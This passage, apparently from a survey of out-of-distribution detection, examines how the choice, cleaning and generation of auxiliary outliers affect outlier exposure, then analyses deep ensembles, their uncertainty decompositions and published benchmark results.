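OE assumes that the auxiliary outliers $D_{\text{out}}^{\text{OE}}$ are disjoint from the OOD test inputs $D_{\text{out}}^{\text{test}}$ but informative about them. They must be disjoint for the test to be fair, because otherwise the outliers would be targeted OOD data. They are informative only if training on them also lowers the network's score on the OOD test inputs. Training determines $r(x)$ only where ID inputs or outliers occur. Elsewhere the score depends on how the network extrapolates, and no theorem guarantees that it extrapolates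 correctly.

Outliers can exclude every test image and still come from the same source as the test set. Hendrycks and colleagues removed all CIFAR images from their outliers, but both the outliers and the CIFAR sets were drawn from 80 Million Tiny Images. The Tiny ImageNet experiment also had a shared source, and training on outliers from ImageNet-22K raised AUROC on other ImageNet classes from 72.8% to 97.9%. A shared source may explain part of such gains. When Bitterwolf and colleagues used OpenImages as outliers, AUROC for CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 rose only from 89.6% to 90.0%, compared with a gain of 5.4 points in Hendrycks and colleagues' 2018 experiment. This comparison is only suggestive, because the two experiments also differ in training and a shared source did not help when CIFAR-100 was ID and CIFAR-10 was OOD.

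Outliers can be informative without resembling the test inputs. The house-number classifier, trained with only natural images as outliers, became better at detecting emojis, with AUROC rising from 96.4% to 99.8%. But training on a narrow set of outliers can leave detection of other kinds almost unchanged. When Bitterwolf and colleagues gave CIFAR-100 classifiers only house numbers as outliers, OE detected house numbers almost perfectly, but its average AUROC on the other test sets was 78.9%, barely above the 77.5% of an ordinary classifier. Using a reject class and ranking inputs by $r$ gave only 66.6%. OE's score still includes the classifier's uncertainty, which here gives some protection against a poor choice of outliers.

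### Results from 2025 and 2026

Recent work still uses OE as a baseline and as a component of new methods, such as the one in *Subspace Learning with Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026). *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) confirms that OE depends on its outliers. It compares two small image networks trained on CIFAR-10, one of which was also trained using OE with natural images as outliers. OE improved detection on most semantic-shift test sets but not on the handwritten digits of MNIST, which look very different from the outliers. It also reduced accuracy on ID classes under background shift by over 10%, which fits the concern about the Yelp reviews.

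Near-OOD inputs remain difficult to detect. *Logit Mixture Outlier Exposure for Fine-grained Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) notes that models trained with OE still struggle to separate ID and OOD inputs clearly. It interpolates between ID and outlier examples in logit space, so that predictions change gradually near the boundary between them, and reports better detection of OOD inputs close to the ID data.

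*AOE* (2026) argues that forcing every outlier to a uniform prediction suppresses differences between predictions too strongly, which can narrow the gap between ID and OOD scores. It replaces the uniform target with the model's own prediction, softened by a temperature learned during training. At a temperature of 2, the outlier predicted as (0.90, 0.05, 0.05) would get the target (0.68, 0.16, 0.16). If training treats that target as fixed, the gradient on the top logit is 0.22 instead of 0.57. The supporting theorem shows that a suitable finite temperature compresses the predictions less than the uniform target does, but less compression does not guarantee better detection. Given the results of Bitterwolf and colleagues, a gain from a new target needs the same controls as a gain from a new loss.

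## Choosing, cleaning and generating the outliers

The losses in the previous section performed about equally well when given the same outliers. The choice of outliers can matter much more, since CIFAR-100 classifiers trained with only house numbers as outliers barely improved on other test sets. A builder therefore has to decide how closely the outliers should resemble the ID data, how varied they should be, how many to use, how thoroughly to remove ID examples from them, and whether to collect or generate them. These decisions affect one another. For example, a search for outliers close to the ID data also turns up more of the ID examples left in the outlier data.

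### Closeness and variety

Mukhoti, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, compared outliers at different distances from the ID data. They trained two networks on CIFAR-100 using OE with house numbers, CIFAR-10 or artificial near-OOD images as outliers. The artificial images came from a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a generator learns to produce images that a second network cannot distinguish from real ones. They also trained the generator to produce images that resembled the training images but on which several separately trained classifiers disagreed. They discarded images with too little disagreement, which might be ID, and those with too much. On ImageNet, the same procedure produced images with patches of familiar objects in an odd order, so that no object was recognisable.

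The table gives AUROC on Tiny ImageNet, which served only as a test set, and on house numbers.

| Outliers | Tiny ImageNet, ResNet-50 | Tiny ImageNet, Wide ResNet | House numbers, ResNet-50 | House numbers, Wide ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.5% | 81.8% | 81.0% | 81.5% |
| House numbers | 80.0% | 82.8% | – | – |
| CIFAR-10 | 83.1% | 83.0% | 83.0% | 84.5% |
| Artificial near-OOD images | 84.4% | 85.6% | 87.0% | 87.2% |

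Closer outliers gave better detection on Tiny ImageNet with both networks, although CIFAR-10 beat house numbers by only 0.2 points with the Wide ResNet. The near-OOD images also helped most against house numbers, which are far-OOD for CIFAR-100. Classification accuracy fell by less than one point in every case. However, the outliers differed in variety as well as closeness, so the experiment cannot separate the two effects. House numbers all look rather alike, CIFAR-10 has ten classes of objects, and the generator learned from a hundred classes.

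*RODEO* (Mirzaei, Jafari and colleagues, 2024) analyses closeness and variety separately in a simple model where each input is a single number. ID inputs follow a normal distribution around 0 with standard deviation 1, and later OOD inputs follow one around 2 with the same spread. If the training outliers also centre on 2, the best boundary is at 1 and misclassifies 16% of each group. If they centre on 4, the boundary moves to 2, and the detector accepts half of the later OOD inputs as ID. The paper proves that the error keeps growing as the training outliers move farther away, with or without an attacker who can slightly alter the inputs.

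However, this result concerns a boundary fixed during training. The detector ranks inputs by their position on the line in both cases, so its AUROC is the same, and setting the threshold on held-out ID inputs would undo the shift. Distance alone therefore does not explain the AUROC gains above.

The direction of the outliers affects the ranking. If the ID data is a small cluster on a map and all the training outliers lie to its east, the best boundary is a straight line between them, and the detector accepts any OOD input to the west. If the outliers form a ring around the cluster, the best boundary is a circle, which excludes OOD inputs on every side. In the limiting case where each distribution shrinks to a point, replacing the single group with a ring lowers the worst-case error from 50% to zero. Real images and texts vary in many more directions than points on a map, so surrounding them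 is much harder.

RODEO tries to get both properties by turning ID images into outliers. For an ID label such as "screw", it looks up related words such as "nail" and removes those too similar in meaning. It also inserts the label into 14 fixed phrases, such as "a photo of a broken screw". It then partly obscures an ID image with noise. A diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise step by step, restores the image while CLIP steers it towards one of the new labels. The result keeps much of the original because the noise was only partial. RODEO discards any result that CLIP still matches too well to the original label, and uses the rest to train a classifier with a reject class.

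Mirzaei and colleagues compared these adapted outliers with a fixed set of ImageNet photographs and with random noise. In each test on a dataset with several classes, one class was ID and the others were OOD. The table shows AUROC on unaltered test images.

| ID data | Noise as outliers | Fixed ImageNet outliers | Adapted outliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 64.4% | 87.3% | 87.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 54.6% | 79.6% | 79.6% |
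| MNIST digits | 60.1% | 90.0% | 99.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST clothing | 62.7% | 93.0% | 95.6% |
| Head CT scans | 59.0% | 61.8% | 87.3% |
| Brain MRI scans | 45.3% | 69.3% | 76.3% |
| Tumour detection scans | 51.7% | 71.8% | 89.0% |
| Covid-19 chest images | 40.7% | 62.7% | 79.6% |
| MVTec-AD (industrial products) | 41.9% | 64.6% | 61.5% |

Adapting ImageNet photographs barely helps with everyday objects, because the photographs are already close enough to them. It adds 7 to 26 points on medical images, which look nothing like ImageNet, but lowers the score by 3 points on photographs of industrial products, where the OOD examples have defects.

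All of these detectors also trained on images altered to fool them. This protects a detector from attack but usually lowers its AUROC on ordinary images. Without this training, the adapted outliers gave 96.1% on head scans instead of 87.3%. PatchCore, which uses a pretrained network and needs no outliers, reached 98.5% on head scans and 99.6% on industrial products. Under attack, its AUROC fell to 1.3% and 6.5%, while RODEO's was 68.6% and 14.9%. Adapted outliers therefore make the most sense for a builder who expects attacks, or who has already chosen OE for data unlike any available photo collection.

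Outliers can also be too close to the ID data. On CIFAR-10, blending ImageNet photographs with ID images lowered AUROC from 87.3% to 59.4%. Images from a diffusion model whose training on the ID data was stopped early gave 29.5%, far worse than chance, probably because they contain so much ID content that the classifier learned to reject it. Outliers must therefore also be distinguishable from the ID data, but the combined measure of closeness and variety that Mirzaei and colleagues propose does not check this. It scores the blended images slightly higher than the plain photographs, at 3.34 against 3.21.

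### Numbers and coverage

A few outliers can be enough if they are targeted OOD data, meaning that they belong to the same classes as the OOD test data. In *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan used a Vision Transformer, a type of image network, pretrained on a large version of ImageNet. With CIFAR-100 as ID and CIFAR-10 as OOD, the network reached an AUROC of about 96% without any outliers. Adding one training image from each of the ten OOD classes raised this to 98.7%, and adding ten from each raised it to 99.46%. If the bank knew that its strange messages would be restaurant bookings, ten examples might similarly help a lot. The bank could not infer from this experiment how many encyclopaedia sentences it would need instead.

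More sentences from the encyclopaedia may not help much at all. Wang, Fang and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Augment Distributions for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, proved a bound that shows why. Let $R_{\text{in}}$ be the expected classification loss of a network with weights $w$, and let $R_{\text{aux}}$ and $R_{\text{test}}$ be its expected OE penalties on the auxiliary outliers and on later OOD inputs. Suppose $\hat{w}$ minimises the training loss on $n$ ID examples and $m$ outliers. Then, under certain conditions and with high probability,

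$$R_{\text{in}}(\hat{w}) + \lambda R_{\text{test}}(\hat{w}) \le \min_w\big[R_{\text{in}}(w) + \lambda R_{\text{aux}}(w)\big] + \lambda L\,W\big(D_{\text{out}}^{\text{test}}, D_{\text{out}}^{\text{OE}}\big) + O\!\left(\tfrac{1}{\sqrt{n}}\right) + O\!\left(\tfrac{1}{\sqrt{m}}\right).$$

$W$ is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance the auxiliary outliers would have to move to match the distribution of the later OOD inputs. $L$ limits how much the penalty can change per unit of distance between inputs. If $W = 3$ and $L = 0.2$, the average penalty on later inputs can exceed that on the outliers by at most 0.6.

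Using four times as many outliers halves the last term but leaves $W$ unchanged. A million more encyclopaedia sentences would make the bank's estimate of the loss on such sentences more precise, but would not bring them any closer to restaurant bookings. The bound explains what can go wrong, but it cannot certify a detector, because the builder cannot calculate $W$ without knowing the later inputs and because the bound applies to the penalty rather than AUROC.

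One response is to mine a large pool for its most useful outliers. The simplest methods pick those that the current model scores as most ID-like, which may mean returning to the same region repeatedly. *POEM* (Ming, Fan and Li, 2022) chooses outliers with some randomness. It keeps a probability distribution over possible linear boundaries between the network's features for ID inputs and for outliers. In each round it draws one boundary from this distribution, selects the outliers nearest to it, trains the network on them with the energy loss, and updates the distribution. Where the boundary is uncertain, different draws select different outliers. This technique, called Thompson sampling, explores uncertain regions while concentrating on outliers that could change the boundary.

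Extrapolation instead creates outliers that the pool does not contain. *Diversified Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection via Informative Extrapolation* (Zhu, Yu and colleagues, 2023) introduces DivOE, which changes the pixels of a fraction of each batch of outliers in several small steps. Each step increases the OE penalty, so the classifier becomes more confident about the image. A limit on the total change keeps the image recognisable as an outlier. The classifier then trains on the changed and unchanged outliers and learns to be unconfident about both. Changing every outlier in the batch can make detection worse, and very large changes do not improve on plain OE.

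Wang and colleagues' method, distributional-augmented learning (DAL), follows from their bound. DAL trains against the worst distribution within a distance $\rho$ of the auxiliary outliers, which replaces $W$ in the bound with $\max(W-\rho, 0)$. In the example above, $\rho = 1$ would reduce the possible excess from 0.6 to 0.4. However, the first term of the bound may rise because the network has to do well on harder outliers. Training could fail when $\rho$ and the search steps were both large. In practice, DAL adjusts each outlier's internal features rather than its pixels. It takes ten steps that increase the penalty while keeping the average change near $\rho$. This might suit text better than DivOE does, since the features of a word can be changed by small amounts even though the word itself can't.

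The table shows average FPR95 from both groups' experiments. Zhu and colleagues used Tiny ImageNet as outliers, and Wang and colleagues used 80 Million Tiny Images. Their test sets also differ, so only comparisons within a column are meaningful.

| Method | CIFAR-10, Zhu and colleagues | CIFAR-100, Zhu and colleagues | CIFAR-10, Wang and colleagues | CIFAR-100, Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
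| Outlier exposure | 13.8% | 27.7% | 4.7% | 43.1% |
| Energy loss | 18.2% | 27.9% | 3.5% | 36.3% |
| POEM | 17.8% | 26.5% | 2.8% | 34.8% |
| DivOE | 11.7% | 24.8% | – | – |
| DAL | – | – | 2.7% | 29.7% |

POEM beats plain OE in three columns and does clearly worse in the first. Most of this variation seems to come from the loss function rather than from mining. POEM improves FPR95 by only 0.3 to 1.5 points over the energy loss on unmined outliers. On ImageNet, Zhu and colleagues found POEM slightly worse than the energy loss (67.8% against 66.9%).

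DivOE and DAL keep OE's loss and change only the outliers, so comparing them with OE shows the effect of the outliers more directly. DivOE gains 2 to 3 points on the CIFAR sets and 1.8 points on ImageNet. It also lowered FPR95 on both CIFAR sets when Zhu and colleagues added it to five other methods, including POEM. DAL gains 13.5 points on CIFAR-100 but only 2 on CIFAR-10, where little error remained.

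On the near-OOD pair with CIFAR-10 as ID and CIFAR-100 as OOD, Wang and colleagues report an FPR95 of 29.4% for OE, 35.1% for POEM and 25.5% for DAL. DAL raised AUROC only slightly, from 94.20% to 94.34%. The outliers come from the same source as both CIFAR sets, so all three figures may overstate the methods' performance.

### ID examples among the outliers

A large collection of outliers will usually contain some ID examples. For instance, a public forum will include posts from people who have lost their bank cards. OE then trains the assistant both to recognise those requests and to assign them low confidence.

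In *Taylor Outlier Exposure*, Fukuda and Aizawa (2024) studied the effect of ID images among the training outliers by adding them on purpose. The resulting set mixes ID and OOD inputs, as wild data does, and $\pi$ is the share of true outliers. At $\pi = 0.05$, 95% of the supposed outliers are ID.

The hidden ID examples have a strong influence because the classifier is usually confident about them. Suppose a ten-class classifier gives an ID image a probability of 0.991 for one class and 0.001 for each of the others. If the image is mislabelled as an outlier, its OE penalty is 6.22, compared with a minimum of $\ln 10 \approx 2.30$, and the gradient on its top logit is 0.89. That is about three times the top-logit gradient of 0.30 for a true outlier with probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.0375 for each of the other eight classes.

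In theory, even heavy contamination can leave the ranking intact. At $\lambda = 0.5$ and $\pi = 0.05$, the classification loss and the penalty balance when a clear ID input has a top probability of 0.71. Only the penalty applies to true outliers, so their top probability still falls to 0.1, and an ideal classifier would separate the two groups easily. Real training does worse because a batch of 128 supposed outliers contains only about six true ones, and the classifier must learn from those six while the other 122 lower its ID confidence.

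Fukuda and Aizawa limit the damage by replacing the logarithm in the penalty with the first few terms of its Taylor series,

$$-\log p = (1-p) + \frac{(1-p)^2}{2} + \frac{(1-p)^3}{3} + \cdots$$

(The published formula has factorials in the denominators, which makes no difference up to the second term.) The logarithm grows without limit as $p$ approaches zero, but the shortened series does not. With two terms, a probability of 0.001 contributes 1.50 instead of 6.91. The penalty for the confident ID image falls to 1.35, barely above the new minimum of 1.31, and its gradient on the top logit falls from 0.89 to 0.0009. The true outlier's gradient also falls, from 0.30 to 0.0056, but is now six times that of the ID image. A larger weight $\lambda$ can offset the overall reduction. Adding more terms brings the penalty closer to ordinary OE.

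With CIFAR-10 as ID and 5% true outliers, average FPR95 over six test sets was 28.1% for OE and 11.4% for TaylorOE. With 10% true outliers, it was 16.8% and 8.7%. With 50%, OE's average fell to 6.6%, and TaylorOE made less difference. On house numbers, for example, it lowered FPR95 from 2.5% to 2.1%. OE may have improved partly because each batch contained more true outliers, since the experiment changed their number and the amount of contamination together.

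The shortened series gives less weight to both hidden ID examples and true outliers about which the classifier is wrongly confident, because it cannot distinguish between them. Yet mining and extrapolation target these same outliers. This weakness would be most likely to show on a near-OOD set such as CIFAR-100, but none of the six test sets was near-OOD.

Mining can also make contamination worse. Suppose a pool of 100,000 forum posts contains 1,000 banking requests, or 1%. If mining selects the 2,000 posts closest to the ID data and 800 of these are banking requests, the contamination rises to 40%. Anyone mining for near-OOD outliers should therefore check the selected examples by hand, even if a random sample of the pool looked clean.

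### Generating outliers instead of collecting them

Generating outliers appeals to builders who have no suitable pool. For text, one approach is to remove the words that tie an ID message to its class. *Pseudo Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection using Pretrained Transformers* (Kim, Jung and colleagues, 2023) masks the tokens related to the ID classes one after another. "I lost my card on the train" might become "I lost my ___ on the train" and then "I ___ my ___ on the train". The method (POE) then trains a network to reject OOD inputs, using the masked sentences as surrogate OOD data.

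The masked sentences keep the length, tone and grammar of the bank's messages, so they are close to the ID data. They should help most if later OOD messages also sound like bank messages but concern something else, such as a lost umbrella. They will probably help less with a poem or a piece of computer code. The network may learn to recognise the gaps instead of unfamiliar topics. Masking also doesn't always turn a message into an outlier. The first masked version above could still be about a bank card, and the bank may not want to reject it. The builder could give such examples softer targets than a plain OOD label.

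A second approach needs only the names of possible OOD classes. *Envisioning Outlier Exposure by Large Language Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Cao, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) introduced EOE for models such as CLIP, which classify an image by comparing it with a list of labels. EOE asks a language model for classes that look similar to the $K$ ID classes and adds the $M$ suggested labels to the list. It then computes softmax probabilities over all $K+M$ labels and scores the image by

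$$s(x) = \max_{k \le K} p_k(x) - \beta \max_{K < j \le K+M} p_j(x).$$

With only the labels "Ragdoll" and "Sphynx" from the earlier classifier, CLIP might give a photograph of a Scottish Fold probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and the detector would probably accept it. If the language model suggests the label "Scottish Fold", the probabilities might become 0.16, 0.04 and 0.80. With $\beta = 0.25$, the score falls from 0.8 to −0.04. Despite its name, EOE does not train the classifier, so a bad list of labels is easy to replace.

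Language models can also write whole outliers. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Synthetic Data Generation*, Abbas, Azmat and colleagues (2025) use them to write substitutes for OOD texts, then train detectors on the results. On nine pairs of ID and OOD datasets, covering tasks such as toxic comment detection and sentiment classification, they report much lower false positive rates than their baselines, down to zero in some cases. The generated texts have no gaps and can cover any topic specified in the prompt. The same approach can supply harmful prompts as outliers for a language model's safety filter.

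Such methods still need information about likely OOD inputs, and a prompt can supply much of it. Researchers often describe the methods as needing no OOD data, which is true in the sense that nobody collects OOD examples. Suppose the bank asks a language model for "messages that a bank's assistant cannot handle". This prompt doesn't specify what customers might write about. If it also mentions restaurants and hotels, and the test set consists of travel and dining requests, the generated messages come close to targeted OOD data. A high score would then mainly reflect the prompt writer's knowledge of the test set.

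EOE requires a similar decision, since the builder must choose among different prompts for far-OOD, near-OOD and fine-grained detection. RODEO's fixed phrases are also based on a guess about the OOD inputs. They include phrases for damaged objects, such as "with a crack", "with a scratch", "with a hole" and "with contamination", which are sensible for a factory. Even so, industrial products were the one case in the earlier table where adapted outliers did worse than ImageNet photographs. Mirzaei and colleagues acknowledge that using the meaning of class labels may seem to give a method unfair guidance, but respond that practitioners normally know such labels, for instance "healthy CT scan images".

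The generator brings in outside information. RODEO's image generator and the version of CLIP that guides it were trained on 67 million images, and its word lists come from a separate language resource. But more pretraining does not necessarily produce better outliers. Stable Diffusion was trained on about five billion images, yet the outliers it generated from prompts alone gave an AUROC of 37.1% on Covid-19 images and 45.8% on tumour scans. RODEO reached 79.6% and 89.0% with its smaller generator. It starts from ID images, which seem to supply information that the larger model lacks. A text generator might likewise benefit from examples of real banking messages.

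A fair test of generated outliers would fix the prompt before anyone chooses the OOD test data, include kinds of OOD test input that the prompt does not mention, and compare the generated outliers with an equal number of collected ones.

Some methods make outliers from the features of ID inputs, without prompts or outside generators. VOS, an earlier method of this kind, models the ID features of each class and samples artificial feature vectors from regions where ID inputs are rare. In experiments by Zhu and colleagues and by Wang and colleagues, it did much worse than training on collected outliers. Its FPR95 on CIFAR-10 was 34.3% and 33.6%, compared with 13.8% and 4.7% for OE. It was also slightly worse than the energy score of an ordinary classifier (32.8% and 33.2%), which uses no outliers.

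*BootOOD* (Wang, Qin and colleagues, 2025) reports better results for this approach. It relies on neural collapse, a pattern in which the features of each class gather tightly around the class mean and have similar lengths by the end of training. BootOOD makes artificial OOD features by applying simple transformations to ID features. It then trains a small extra part of the network, rather than the main classifier, to separate the two by length, with OOD features shorter than ID features. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a 200-class version of ImageNet, BootOOD outperformed earlier methods that train without collected outliers, and was competitive with leading OE methods.

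BootOOD comes closest to needing no OOD data, but it still assumes that real OOD inputs will produce shorter features than ID inputs. The ID data cannot guarantee this, so the impossibility results in the first section apply here too. If a request for a restaurant table produces features as long as those of a banking request, the detector has no basis for rejecting it.

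## Building an ensemble and scoring with it

The results of outlier exposure depend on how well the builder chooses examples to stand in for later OOD inputs, whereas a deep ensemble needs no outlier data. The builder trains several networks on the same labelled ID examples and combines their outputs. Ensembles usually detect OOD inputs better than their individual members do. Experiments suggest that disagreement among the networks is not the main reason, although the usual argument for ensembles is that the networks will agree on familiar inputs, where the training data constrain all of them, and disagree on unfamiliar ones.

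### Training the members

Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, proposed the method as an alternative to Bayesian neural networks, which learn a probability distribution over the weights and are harder to train. The builder creates $M$ copies of a network, five by default, and gives each its own random starting weights. Each copy then trains on the whole training set, in its own random order. The loss should be a proper scoring rule, meaning that its expected value is lowest when the predicted probabilities equal the true ones. The ordinary classification loss qualifies. For a new input $x$, the builder runs all the networks and averages their probabilities:

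$$\bar p_k(x) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} p_k^{(m)}(x).$$

The recipe's one optional step adds altered copies of the training inputs. Each copy differs from the original by 1% of the input's range, in the direction that raises the loss. Training on these copies smooths the predictions around the training data.

Older ensembles often train each member on a different random sample of the training data, drawn with replacement, so that the members differ. Each sample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples, and Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that training on these samples made their networks worse. Random starting weights and random ordering of the data made the members differ enough, because a neural network's training loss has many minima.

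With five members, the bank from the earlier sections would need five times as much computation to train its assistant and about five times as much to process each message. Training the members in parallel saves time but no computation. If the bank fine-tunes a pretrained language model, all five members start from the same pretrained weights. Only the new output layer and the order of the examples differ, so the members may be more alike than networks trained from scratch.

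### Splitting the ensemble's uncertainty

The entropy of the averaged prediction, or total entropy, can be high because each member is unsure or because confident members contradict each other. A short derivation separates the two. Inserting the definition of $\bar p_k$ outside the logarithm gives

$$H(\bar p) = -\sum_k \bar p_k \log \bar p_k = -\frac{1}{M}\sum_m\sum_k p_k^{(m)} \log \bar p_k.$$

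Since $\log \bar p_k = \log p_k^{(m)} - \log\big(p_k^{(m)}/\bar p_k\big)$, this becomes

$$H(\bar p) = \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_m H\big(p^{(m)}\big)}_{\text{average member entropy}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_m\sum_k p_k^{(m)} \log\frac{p_k^{(m)}}{\bar p_k}}_{\text{mutual information}}.$$

The second term is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence of each member's prediction from the ensemble's. It is zero if all members make the same prediction and positive otherwise. It is called the mutual information because, if we pick a member at random and draw a class from its prediction, the term equals the average information the class gives about which member we picked.

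Two ensembles with two members and two classes show the difference. Entropies are in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms.

| Members' predictions | Average prediction | Total entropy | Average member entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.693 | 0.325 | 0.368 |
| (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |

Mutual information looks attractive for OOD detection because it differs between these two cases, while any score computed from the average prediction is the same for both. For an ID message that fits two request types equally well, like the earlier one about a payment, well-trained members should all predict something like (0.5, 0.5), which gives a mutual information near zero. By the same reasoning, the common side of the one-euro coin, which outlier exposure confuses with a poker chip, would also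 have low mutual information and so would not be flagged as OOD.

However, mutual information works poorly with outlier exposure. If every member has learned to predict a uniform distribution for outliers, the members all agree, so the mutual information is zero.

### Disagreement as a score

Xia and Bouganis (2022), in *On the Usefulness of Deep Ensemble Diversity for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, tested whether disagreement among ensemble members identifies OOD images. They trained five ResNet-50 networks on 200 ImageNet classes and used nine OOD sets, ranging from similar ImageNet classes to textures, medical photographs and random noise. The table gives the average over all nine sets and the result on the similar classes, which are near-OOD. Entropy and mutual information have a minus sign in the detector, so a higher score still means more ID.

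| Score | Networks | AUROC, average | FPR95, average | AUROC, near-OOD | FPR95, near-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 1 | 86.0% | 62.1% | 78.2% | 82.3% |
| Energy | 1 | 88.6% | 47.7% | 76.0% | 82.6% |
| Total entropy | 5 | 88.2% | 58.0% | 79.7% | 80.9% |
| Average member entropy | 5 | 88.1% | 57.5% | 79.8% | 80.4% |
| Mutual information | 5 | 83.5% | 78.8% | 77.9% | 84.2% |
| Average energy | 5 | 90.2% | 43.4% | 77.6% | 80.5% |

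The mutual information of five networks was a worse OOD score than the entropy of a single network. On iNaturalist, a set of plant and animal photographs, 90.1% of OOD images were wrongly accepted with mutual information, compared with 59.2% with single-network entropy. Subtracting mutual information from the total entropy, which leaves the average entropy of the members, barely changed the average results.

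The decomposition itself partly explains this. Members can only disagree strongly if they are individually confident, and these networks tended to make low-confidence predictions on OOD images. Suppose two members predict (0.9, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.5) for a difficult ID image, and (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6) for an OOD image. The OOD image has higher total entropy (0.69 against 0.61) and higher average member entropy (0.67 against 0.51), but lower mutual information (0.02 against 0.10). A detector based on mutual information would therefore wrongly rank the ID image as more likely to be OOD.

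The two terms also have different ranges. With $M$ members, mutual information cannot exceed $\ln M$, or 1.61 for five members, whereas the average entropy over 200 classes can reach 5.30. Total entropy therefore mostly follows the average member entropy. Xia and Bouganis compared ID and OOD images with the same average member entropy and found that mutual information hardly differed between them on most sets, though it helped a little on textures.

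Mutual information gave the best result on one set, ImageNet-O, whose creators selected images that a trained network classifies with high confidence. Members that are each confident can disagree strongly with one another, so disagreement may be useful as a second check against confident mistakes, even though it is a poor main score. A builder who has unlabelled messages from deployment could also train the members to disagree on those messages, as the next section describes.

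Xia and Bouganis offer a different reason for the success of ensembles. Each network with its score is already an OOD detector, and different networks make different detection errors, so averaging cancels some of the errors. If a network's uncertainty $U_m(x)$ is rescaled into a probability $q_m(x) = aU_m(x) + b$ that the input is OOD, then Jensen's inequality gives, for an OOD input,

$$-\log\Big(\frac{1}{M}\sum_m q_m(x)\Big) \le -\frac{1}{M}\sum_m \log q_m(x).$$

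The same holds for ID inputs with $1-q_m$. The averaged detector's loss is therefore no higher than the average loss of its members. It may not beat the best member, and the inequality applies to this loss, not to AUROC or FPR95.

This view suggests starting with the score that works best for one network and averaging it across the ensemble. Energy did best on average in the table, both for one network and for five. One network with the energy score had a lower average FPR95 than five networks with total entropy, and used a fifth of the compute. The choice is less clear for near-OOD images, where entropy had the higher AUROC and the two scores had almost the same FPR95. A bank worried mainly about questions on products it does not offer has reason to test both.

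### A larger network instead of several

An ensemble of five networks has five times the parameters of one, so a fair comparison should include a single larger network. *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (Abe, Buchanan and colleagues, 2022) compared ensembles with larger single networks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Its main OOD test sets kept the classes the networks had learned but used newly collected photographs, images from another source, or artificially blurred and distorted images. These are background shifts, and the study mostly measured how well the models classified the images, not whether they could reject them.

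For part of the analysis, they measured uncertainty as $U(p) = 1-\sum_k p_k^2$, which also splits into an average over members and a disagreement term:

$$U(\bar p) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_m U\big(p^{(m)}\big) + \sum_k \text{Var}_m\big(p_k^{(m)}\big).$$

For the predictions (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9), the total uncertainty is 0.50, with 0.18 from the members' own uncertainty and 0.32 from their disagreement. Disagreement was higher on shifted images than on ID images, as expected. But when Abe and colleagues compared images with the same average member uncertainty, the difference almost disappeared. They tested ten ensembles on CIFAR-10 and three on ImageNet, and the remaining differences were either at most a few percentage points or not statistically significant. Xia and Bouganis later found a similar result for unseen classes, so it does not seem to depend on the kind of shift.

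The disagreement term also measures how much averaging helps on an input, which helps explain this. The Brier score is the squared distance between a prediction and the correct answer, written as 1 for the right class and 0 for the others. If the first class is correct in the example above, the members' Brier scores are 0.02 and 1.62, with an average of 0.82. The ensemble predicts (0.5, 0.5) and scores 0.50, an improvement of 0.32 over that average. This improvement always equals the disagreement term. A larger network might improve the score by as much.

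To test this, they compared an ensemble of four ResNet-18 networks with one wider network, a WideResNet-18-4. The two had nearly the same Brier score, 0.084 on CIFAR-10 and 0.210 on CIFAR-10.1, a newly collected version of the CIFAR-10 test set. Both also improved on a single ResNet-18 for mostly the same images. The correlation between their improvements was 0.81 on CIFAR-10 and 0.76 on CIFAR-10.1, about as high as between two ensembles of matching performance.

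A further experiment used 137 CIFAR-10 networks and 78 ImageNet networks from earlier studies. Among single networks, accuracy on ID images closely predicted accuracy on shifted images. Ensembles were more accurate on shifted images than their members, but only by as much as this trend would predict from their higher ID accuracy. Mixing architectures in one ensemble did not change this. Abe and colleagues still consider ensembles a reliable way to improve a model, because finding and training a single network that matches them is not always easy.

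### Differences between training runs

Fang, Tao and colleagues (2023) found in *Revisiting Deep Ensemble for Out-of-Distribution Detection* that networks with almost identical classification accuracy can differ widely in detection, which is a reason to prefer ensembles that the accuracy results do not cover. (This is a different group from the Fang and colleagues who proved the learnability theorems.) They trained five DenseNet-121 networks on ImageNet with different random seeds, and all five had accuracies between 74.25% and 74.46%. On iNaturalist, however, their FPR95 ranged from 52.9% to 60.9% with the energy score. With RankFeat, which removes the strongest component of a network's inner features before scoring, it ranged from 46.6% to 84.7%. RankFeat did clearly better than the energy score on one of the five networks and much worse on another.

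They explain this through the loss landscape, the surface that gives the loss for every setting of the weights. Training with different seeds leads to separate low points, which they call modes. The networks at these modes all have low loss on ID data, but nothing in the training makes them behave alike on OOD data. Averaging cancels some of the differences. Averaging several slightly perturbed copies of a single trained network helped less than averaging independent networks.

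The modes may be less separate than they look. Swapping two neurons together with all their connections moves a network in the loss landscape without changing its predictions. *Out-of-Distribution Detection via Deep Multi-Comprehension Ensemble* (2024) points out that networks differing only in their starting weights can end up in the same low-loss region or in a symmetric copy of it, and so add little variety. Distance between weights is therefore weak evidence for the explanation, but the measured spread in FPR95 does not depend on whether the explanation is correct.

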